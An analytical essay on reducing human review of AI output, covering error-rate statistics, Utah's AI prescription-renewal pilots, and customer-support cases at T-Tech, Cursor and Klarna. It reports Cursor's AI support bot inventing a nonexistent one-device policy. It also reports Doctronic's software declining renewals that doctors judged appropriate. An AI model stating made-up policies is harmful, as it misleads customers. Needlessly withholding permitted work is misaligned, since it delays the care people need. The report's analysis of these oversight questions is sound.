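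Kotte tested six open models, all much less capable than the best current ones, on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text. Their average confidence was between 74% and 97%, although their error rates ranged from 3% to 80%. On new examples from the same data, the guarantee almost always held, with only one of 409 approved settings exceeding its target. But when he set a threshold on one dataset and used it on another, the error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 trials. This test was severe because the models were wrong at least 40% of the time on the new datasets. A retailer that sets its threshold using summer questions and keeps it for Christmas returns would face a milder version of the same problem.

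Kotte also proved that a method can't guarantee its target when the data may change in any way if it receives feedback only on whether its released answers were right. It also needs results for the answers it held back. The retailer would have the opposite gap, because its reviewers see only the drafts the software holds back. The retailer would also need to check a random sample of the released drafts.

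Confidence scores can still be very useful. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a model answered 1,218 test questions with an error rate of 7.3%. Among the 80% of answers with the highest confidence, the rate was 2.6%. The other fifth contained 64 of the 89 errors. The 427 most confident answers contained no errors, though by the rule of three the true error rate for such answers could still be as high as about 0.7%.

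If the retailer's score worked as well, the least confident 2,000 drafts would contain about 288 of the day's 400 errors. Reviewers who read only those drafts and caught 60% of the errors in them would miss 115, and another 112 would go out in drafts nobody read. Customers would receive 227 errors a day instead of the 160 they would receive under full review, and the retailer would save $8,000 a day. That saving is about $119 per extra error, which is worthwhile if an error costs $50 but not if it costs $20,000.

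A strict threshold for releasing output without review can leave too few released cases to prove much. In *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), software that classifies defects on industrial surfaces sent 237 of 270 cases to people. It made no mistakes on the other 33, but the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on such cases had a lower bound of 89.4%.

Two models with nearly the same accuracy may need very different amounts of review. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patients' records, with questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. Under the same rule for using each model's stated confidence, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of its cases to a person to reach 76% reliability, while Sonnet 5 had to send 29.6%. These figures also depend on how well people handle the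 cases they receive. Where nobody has measured this, Chatrath and colleagues recommend reporting the lowest human success rate at which the system would still meet its target.

*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind in live use at T-Tech. One model proposes the next step in a support case, and a second estimates how likely a human operator would be to accept it. The system carries out steps that affect the customer only when that estimate is high enough. It completed 45% of sessions without an operator.

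T-Tech sets its threshold so that operators would accept a chosen share of the released steps, for example 90%. Operators accepted 92% of the model's proposals to transfer a chat but only 51% of the text messages it proposed. Acceptance measures agreement, which isn't the same as accuracy, since 37% of all rejections came from operators' preferences or concerned optional steps.

T-Tech's safeguards resemble Dodge's plan, applied to one topic at a time. Topics with few examples stay under human approval. If a warning measure such as customer satisfaction falls too far for one topic, the system returns only that topic to human approval. The company then retrains the models on new cases and sets a new threshold before it restarts automation.

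### What a rate means for one customer

A customer receives one reply, and knowing that 99.9% of replies are right doesn't tell her whether hers is. Williams argues similarly that a generated legal document is "a particular writing, not a sample from a space of writings", and concludes that statistical methods do not apply.

This is good advice for a lawyer who files one important brief, because she can check that brief and doesn't need to rely on an average. A company that answers 10,000 messages a day, however, has to choose one procedure for messages it hasn't yet received. Williams is right that one correct reply is very weak evidence about the next, but a random sample of 3,000 past replies is good evidence of how a procedure will perform. He also wants researchers to measure error rates for each legal task. The American Bar Association's guidance, which he analyses, allows a lawyer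 to check less when earlier testing of a tool gives her a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

The objection also applies to human review. If one draft in 1,000 is wrong and reviewers catch 60% of errors, review lowers the error rate to one approved reply in 2,500, but a customer still can't tell whether hers is wrong.

A reviewer learns things about a particular message that the average error rate leaves out. If a refund complaint also mentions a smell of gas, the retailer should use the error rate for gas safety replies instead of the one for refund replies. It can keep dividing messages into narrower groups, but each group has fewer past cases and so a weaker bound on its error rate. For a customer with a discontinued heater, a home oxygen supply and a smell of gas, there may be no past cases at all. A person should then read the draft, because no error rate can justify sending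 it unread.

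## What happened when review was reduced: Utah's prescription pilots and customer support

Utah has set out in a public contract how an AI system can move from having all of its output reviewed to having only a sample reviewed. In October 2025 the state agreed to let Doctronic, which has a medical chatbot, use its software to renew prescriptions, a job that state law reserves for licensed professionals. Some customer support companies removed human review of their replies much faster and published far less about how they made that decision.

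The Utah pilots can't yet show what happens when review ends. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that doctors were still reviewing every refill in July 2026, six months after the service opened, though the company expected to switch to fully automated refills soon. So far, the pilots provide conditions for ending review and some early results to test those conditions against.

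### The Doctronic agreement

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend a state rule for a company that wants to test an AI product, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for Doctronic. The agreement is titled a draft, but the parties signed it in October 2025 for a 12-month term.

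A patient who wants a renewal proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national record of the drugs that pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in her health. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it passes her to a doctor. It can't start a new drug or change a dose, and the roughly 190 drugs it can renew include no controlled substances.

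The agreement reduces review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Only phase one requires review before release. Phase two's later review makes sense for tablets a patient takes for three months, because a doctor who finds a mistake the next day can still phone her. It would make less sense for a reply about relighting a gas heater, which the customer may follow within minutes. However, the plan sets no deadline for the later review, and a check after six weeks would protect the patient much less.

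The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including how often doctors agree with the software and how often patients or pharmacists ask for a doctor, but it sets no pass mark for any of these measures. That was defensible in October 2025, when nobody knew how often doctors would agree with the software, or with each other, about renewals. But without a pass mark, officials can decide what counts as good enough after they see the results. The review plan also doesn't specify any result that would send the pilot back to phase one, although the state can cancel the whole agreement at any time.

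Doctronic's application cited a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. Both of the company's founders are among its authors. The software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its first diagnosis matched in 81%. This is weak evidence about renewals, because working out why someone has a new cough is a different task from deciding whether a blood pressure tablet still suits a patient who has taken it for six years.

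### Which 250 cases

Published accounts disagree about when phase one ends. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, puts the end after the first 250 patients, which matches the signed agreement. *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), a January note from the law firm Hooper Lundy, puts it after the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class.

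The second figure matches the current rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state amended the agreement so that each group of medicines advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move.

The amendment makes the test much stricter. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular drugs and women's health. If 250 cases were spread evenly over nine classes, each class would have about 28, and 28 clean cases put an upper bound of about 10% on the error rate. With 250 clean cases in each class, that bound falls to 1.2%.

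Counting prescriptions instead of patients weakens the test a little. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare (*Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*) that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second drug, and sometimes a third. If 250 prescriptions come from 100 patients, and the software's mistakes come from misunderstanding a patient's history, the state has tested only 100 histories and the bound is closer to 3%.

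A drug class can also be too broad. The cardiovascular class contained atorvastatin, a very common cholesterol drug, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms and can cause dangerous ones. The class could reach 250 prescriptions with hardly any for flecainide. The state has since removed flecainide from the list, along with butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache tablets. Removing a rare and risky drug protects patients better than requiring a larger count would, because the necessary cases might take years to accumulate.

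Fierce Healthcare also reports that doctors will check a 10% sample in phase two. But the agreement requires them to check all of the next 1,000 patients' renewals, and the changes listed in the state's FAQ don't include a smaller sample.

### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. The percentages below come from Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The last column applies them to 100 requests.

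| Result | Reported share | Per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal | 72% of requests | 72 |
| First doctor agreed | 91% of those | 66 |
| First or second doctor agreed | 97% of those | 70 |
| Software passed the request to a doctor | 28% of requests | 28 |
| Doctor thought this overly cautious | 31% of those | 9 |

Neither article gives the number of cases, which makes the percentages hard to interpret. If doctors had reviewed 100 recommended renewals, an agreement rate of 91% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 84% to 95%. With 1,000 renewals, the interval would be about 89% to 93%.

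According to TechTarget, when the first doctor didn't approve a renewal, which happened 9% of the time, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. Some of these doctors may have been right to ask and others too careful, so the renewals were not necessarily wrong.

The 97% figure favors the software because a second doctor examined only the renewals that the first had not approved, and a renewal counted as a success if either doctor approved it. Even if the second doctor had decided by tossing a coin, the figure would have risen from 91% to about 95.5%. To find out how many renewals the first doctor approved by mistake, Doctronic would also have to send a random sample of approvals to a second doctor, without revealing the first one's decision.

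All the reviewers worked for Doctronic and knew that it hoped to end the review, which could have influenced even honest reviewers. They were also judging a system that was usually right, and in that situation Biro's physicians missed two-thirds of the planted errors. Neither article mentions a test with planted errors, so the share of errors that Doctronic's doctors caught is unknown, and without it the agreement rate can't be turned into an error rate.

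The agreement rate is more useful when compared with how often two doctors agree. In State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, officials reported that reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now asks companies to publish this comparison, along with the date of each phase change and the results that justified it. Requiring the comparison is a good idea because 91% agreement would be poor if doctors agreed with each other 99% of the time, but good if they agreed 90% of the time. The comparison still can't reveal mistakes that doctors and the software both make.

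Other early signs were reassuring but limited. About three months after launch, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk of each disagreement between its software and its doctors as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. But a doctor approved every prescription in those three months, so the lack of reported incidents is evidence about the software and doctors working together. Phase three will remove the doctors from at least 90% of cases.

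### Making the software less cautious

In nine of every 100 requests, the software did not renew a prescription that a doctor thought it should have. A doctor still attended to those patients, so the harm was mainly delay, which matters because people who run out of tablets often stop taking them. The state nevertheless told the company that it was in no hurry, writing in its data sheet that "for a new system like this, overcaution is appropriate and welcome," as quoted by TechTarget.

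Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The 91% figure would not describe the retuned system, because it covers only renewals that the more cautious version recommended. A less cautious version would also recommend some of the cases that the first one did not, and doctors thought the first version was right in 69% of its decisions not to recommend renewal.

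Suppose the software starts to recommend 80 of every 100 requests instead of 72. If doctors agree with 91% of the original 72 but only half of the extra eight, the overall agreement rate falls only from 91% to about 87%. That small drop makes it easy to miss how often doctors disagree with the new recommendations, so the company should report the extra cases separately. Doctors should also review them before issue, even if the rest of the drug group has reached phase two.

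### What the reviewing doctors could not see

Doctors used the information the software had collected to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If that information omitted a patient's newly developed kidney disease, the doctor might have no way of knowing about it and would reach the same decision as the software.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) considers whether to require access to each patient's full medical record. A dispensing record shows which drugs a patient collected. A medical record may also contain her blood test results, a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder that makes her antidepressant risky, or a note that a specialist told her to stop taking a drug. The memo concedes that this information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

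The office decided not to require records. It recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share them or to accept a free video appointment, and note the reason when they decline. It argued mainly that other ways of renewing a prescription rely on no better information. Pharmacists in Utah can already give an emergency refill from the dispensing record alone, and doctors covering for a colleague often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review. Requiring records would also exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since by one estimate 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

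The comparison with ordinary practice is fair, just as it is fair to compare AI drafts with the replies staff would otherwise write. But two of the memo's other arguments are weak. The first is that a doctor reviews every renewal in phase one, but this stops being true in phase two. The second is that the drug list leaves out medicines requiring routine laboratory tests. Yet the same memo says kidney tests matter for metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, and proposes a compulsory blood test for patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug also on the list.

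The memo's rules for particular drugs are more convincing. Before each renewal of a blood thinner such as apixaban, the software would have to ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, planned surgery and new painkillers. Any "yes" would send the request to a doctor. The patient would first get a 30-day supply, then see a doctor at about 90 days and have a doctor's review twice a year. These rules would keep a doctor involved where a mistake could be fatal, no matter how well the software handles renewals of allergy tablets.

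### The medical board's objection

The state's medical licensing board learned about the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. According to the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), every refill requires a fresh clinical decision, because doses need adjusting and new drugs can interact with old ones. Without that decision, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

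The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that a licensed physician reviewed every refill in phase one, so the program was "already operating safely at the standard of care". It added that medical specialists had examined the plan before launch and the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

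This was a good reason not to stop the pilot in April, but it doesn't address the board's objection to refills without a doctor, which is about the later phases. The promise to cancel the pilot if it misses its benchmarks is also hard to assess because the review plan has no numbers.

The board's argument is also incomplete, because it describes what doctors ought to do at each refill, while the state's memo suggests that many do much less. If the usual alternative is a covering doctor who clicks through a queue of requests, software that asks about side effects every time could be an improvement. Only a comparison of patients' outcomes under the two systems would show whether it is, and the state had no robust evidence of benefits when it reviewed the pilot at three months.

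Part of the dispute was about authority. The board's chair, Alan Smith, speaking for himself, complained in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News that the state had in effect told members they had no say. The state has since set up a working group with the board and asked it to help assess about 40 proposals for new pilots. The American College of Physicians (ACP) urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without "clear, independently validated evidence" that they are safe. This demand is more useful than a call for suspension because it specifies what evidence would change the critics' minds.

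### Who answers for an unreviewed renewal

Every renewal carries a licensed doctor's name, and the state's FAQ describes that doctor as an "accountable practitioner behind every order". In the signed agreement, however, the state's licensing division promised not to discipline a provider merely for being the named prescriber, as long as she doesn't deal directly with the patient or another provider.

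From phase two, that doctor may not see a renewal until after the pharmacy has it, and in phase three she may never see it. The promise keeps her from taking the blame for errors she had little control over, but it also means that the pharmacist can infer very little from her name on a prescription. Accountability then rests mostly with the company, which patients can still sue.

Doctronic's terms of service made even that doubtful. According to the state's memo, the terms said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office asked Doctronic to delete the malpractice clause and lift the cap for renewals. The office's slides for the board list clearer liability terms among the changes to the pilot.

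A cap like this would also weaken the company's financial reason to keep reviewing. If a review costs $11 and catches 60% of errors, review breaks even at an error rate of about 9% for a company that expects to lose $200 per error, and at about 0.09% for one that expects to lose $20,000. A company whose terms held up in court could save money by ending review at an error rate a hundred times higher than it could without them.

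Utah wrote a stricter rule into its contract with Nolla Health, whose software treats acne. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* bars Nolla from using terms that "disclaim, limit, restrict, or exclude" its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output, and requires it to show the state its terms before the service opens. Companies in the program must also carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or show that they can pay claims themselves.

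### Stricter tests in the newer agreements

In October 2026 Utah approved three more health pilots that could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). They cover prescription renewals, acne and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy announced at the same time that it would work with third-party evaluators, who will review anonymized decision logs and try to break the systems' safeguards. This should make the state less dependent on the companies' own doctors.

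Two agreements made after Doctronic's include numerical pass marks. Legion Health, whose software renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, must meet one at each of its first two stages, according to a fact sheet from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

| Pilot | Task | Condition for ending review before issue |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renewing about 190 drugs | 250 prescriptions in the drug group and the state's approval |
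| Legion Health | Renewing psychiatric drugs | Over 98% agreement with a doctor in the first 250 requests |
| Nolla Health | Diagnosing mild acne and prescribing creams | At least 95% agreement with doctors, and no missed hard stops, in hundreds of cases |

Legion must then exceed 99% agreement over the next 1,000 requests, which doctors review afterwards, before it moves to monthly random samples.

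To exceed 98% agreement with doctors over 250 requests, Legion's software can have at most four disagreements. A system with a true disagreement rate of 3% has about a 13% chance of passing this stage. It would probably fail the second stage, which allows at most nine disagreements in 1,000 requests, because it would produce about 30.

Doctronic's early results would fail Legion's test with either the 91% or the 97% figure. That doesn't mean Legion's software is better, because its task is narrower and doctors may find it easier to agree. Legion's software also sends patients who are pregnant or have suicidal thoughts or signs of mania straight to a person.

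A very high pass mark can also reward a company for having reviewers who check less. If two careful doctors would agree on only 95% of requests, software can exceed 98% agreement only when its reviewers defer to it. A state could guard against this by planting errors among the requests and excluding results from reviewers who miss too many.

Nolla's test comes closer to this. Two doctors must independently approve every prescription in the first stage, so the state can see how often they agree with each other as well as with the software. The software must hand a patient to a person if the patient has a "hard stop" condition, such as pregnancy or severe acne, and missing even one blocks the move to the next stage. This rule rightly counts severe errors separately, but how well it tests the software depends on how many patients have such a condition. If only 20 of the first 300 do and the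 software catches all 20, the upper bound on its miss rate is still about 14%.

The state's FAQ also has a rule for restoring review in pilots like Nolla's. The company must report a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach to regulators within 24 hours, and must immediately return to having doctors review everything. Like Australia's rule for imported food, this one applies automatically, so nobody has to argue for restoring review first. But it applies only to harm that someone has noticed and connected with the software. A slow fall in the agreement rate would not trigger it, so detecting one depends on the monthly samples.

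In the last stage, Nolla's doctors must check at least 10% of cases a month, compared with Doctronic's 5% to 10%. If a pilot handles 1,000 renewals a month and makes the same dangerous mistake in two of them, a 10% sample has about a 19% chance of including at least one of the two, and a 5% sample has about a 10% chance. The pilots therefore have to rely mainly on the drug lists and hard stops to prevent harm from rare errors.

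None of the five current prescribing and treatment pilots has publicly left the full-review stage. The FAQ covers all five and gives the rules for advancing, but it doesn't report that any has advanced. Doctronic's first 12 months ended in October 2026, and according to the FAQ, the state decides on any extension. Nolla's year starts only when it opens its service to customers.

### Cursor's invented policy

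Customer support offers examples of what happens when no person reviews AI output before it reaches customers, though with much less data. In April 2025 some users of Cursor, a program for writing code, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. When one of them emailed support, a reply signed "Sam" said this was intended because a subscription covered only one device.

Cursor had no such policy, and Sam was an AI system. The user posted the answer online, and other customers announced they were cancelling, as Ars Technica and other outlets reported that month. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, apologised publicly for an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". He said a change meant to make logins more secure had probably caused the problem, and that the company would label AI replies to support emails from then on.

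A reviewer with a list of Cursor's real policies would have had a good chance of stopping this reply, because the invented rule was in the text. A label is a warning to customers to be more careful, but a customer who reads about a device limit in a labelled email still can't tell whether the limit exists.

Cursor published no error rate for its support system before or after the incident, and a single bad reply is not enough to estimate one. It also announced no test that the system had passed before it began answering customers unaided. The mistake became known because a customer happened to complain in public.

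The timing suggests that a sudden rise in questions about one topic would be a useful trigger for restoring review. A new fault makes many people ask the same question at once, before the company's help pages have an answer. The invented retailer's software could count messages by topic and, when a topic suddenly becomes ten times as common, hold back every draft on it until a person has written down the correct answer. This would add little work on an ordinary day.

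### Klarna's return to human agents

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, moved to automated support on a far larger scale. In a February 2024 press release, it announced that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna compared this to the work of 700 full-time agents. It also reported that customers finished in under two minutes instead of 11, that they were about as satisfied as with human agents, and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%.

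Those figures measure speed, satisfaction and repeat contact. Klarna also said the assistant was more accurate than people at resolving customers' problems, but the press release gave no error rate. If one conversation in 1,000 had contained a serious mistake, 2,300 customers would have received one in the first month. The drop in repeat enquiries is encouraging, but any customers who gave up would also have contributed to it.

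In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting remote support workers so that customers could always reach a person.

Klarna's assistant kept handling most of the chats, and by late 2025 the company compared its work to that of about 850 agents. The many headlines that described this as a retreat from AI therefore overstated the change. Customers gained the option to ask for a person, but that doesn't help someone who believes a plausible wrong answer.

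Klarna had not announced in advance what result would make it bring people back. Its chief executive decided to do so 15 months after the press release, based on a judgement about quality. The company published no figures on how far quality had fallen or whether it later recovered, so outsiders can't tell whether Klarna automated too much or only the wrong conversations.

T-Tech's published figures don't include an error rate either, but its support system shows that a company can decide beforehand when to restore human review. If satisfaction with replies about refunds fell far enough, those replies would need human approval again, while topics that were going well would stay automated.
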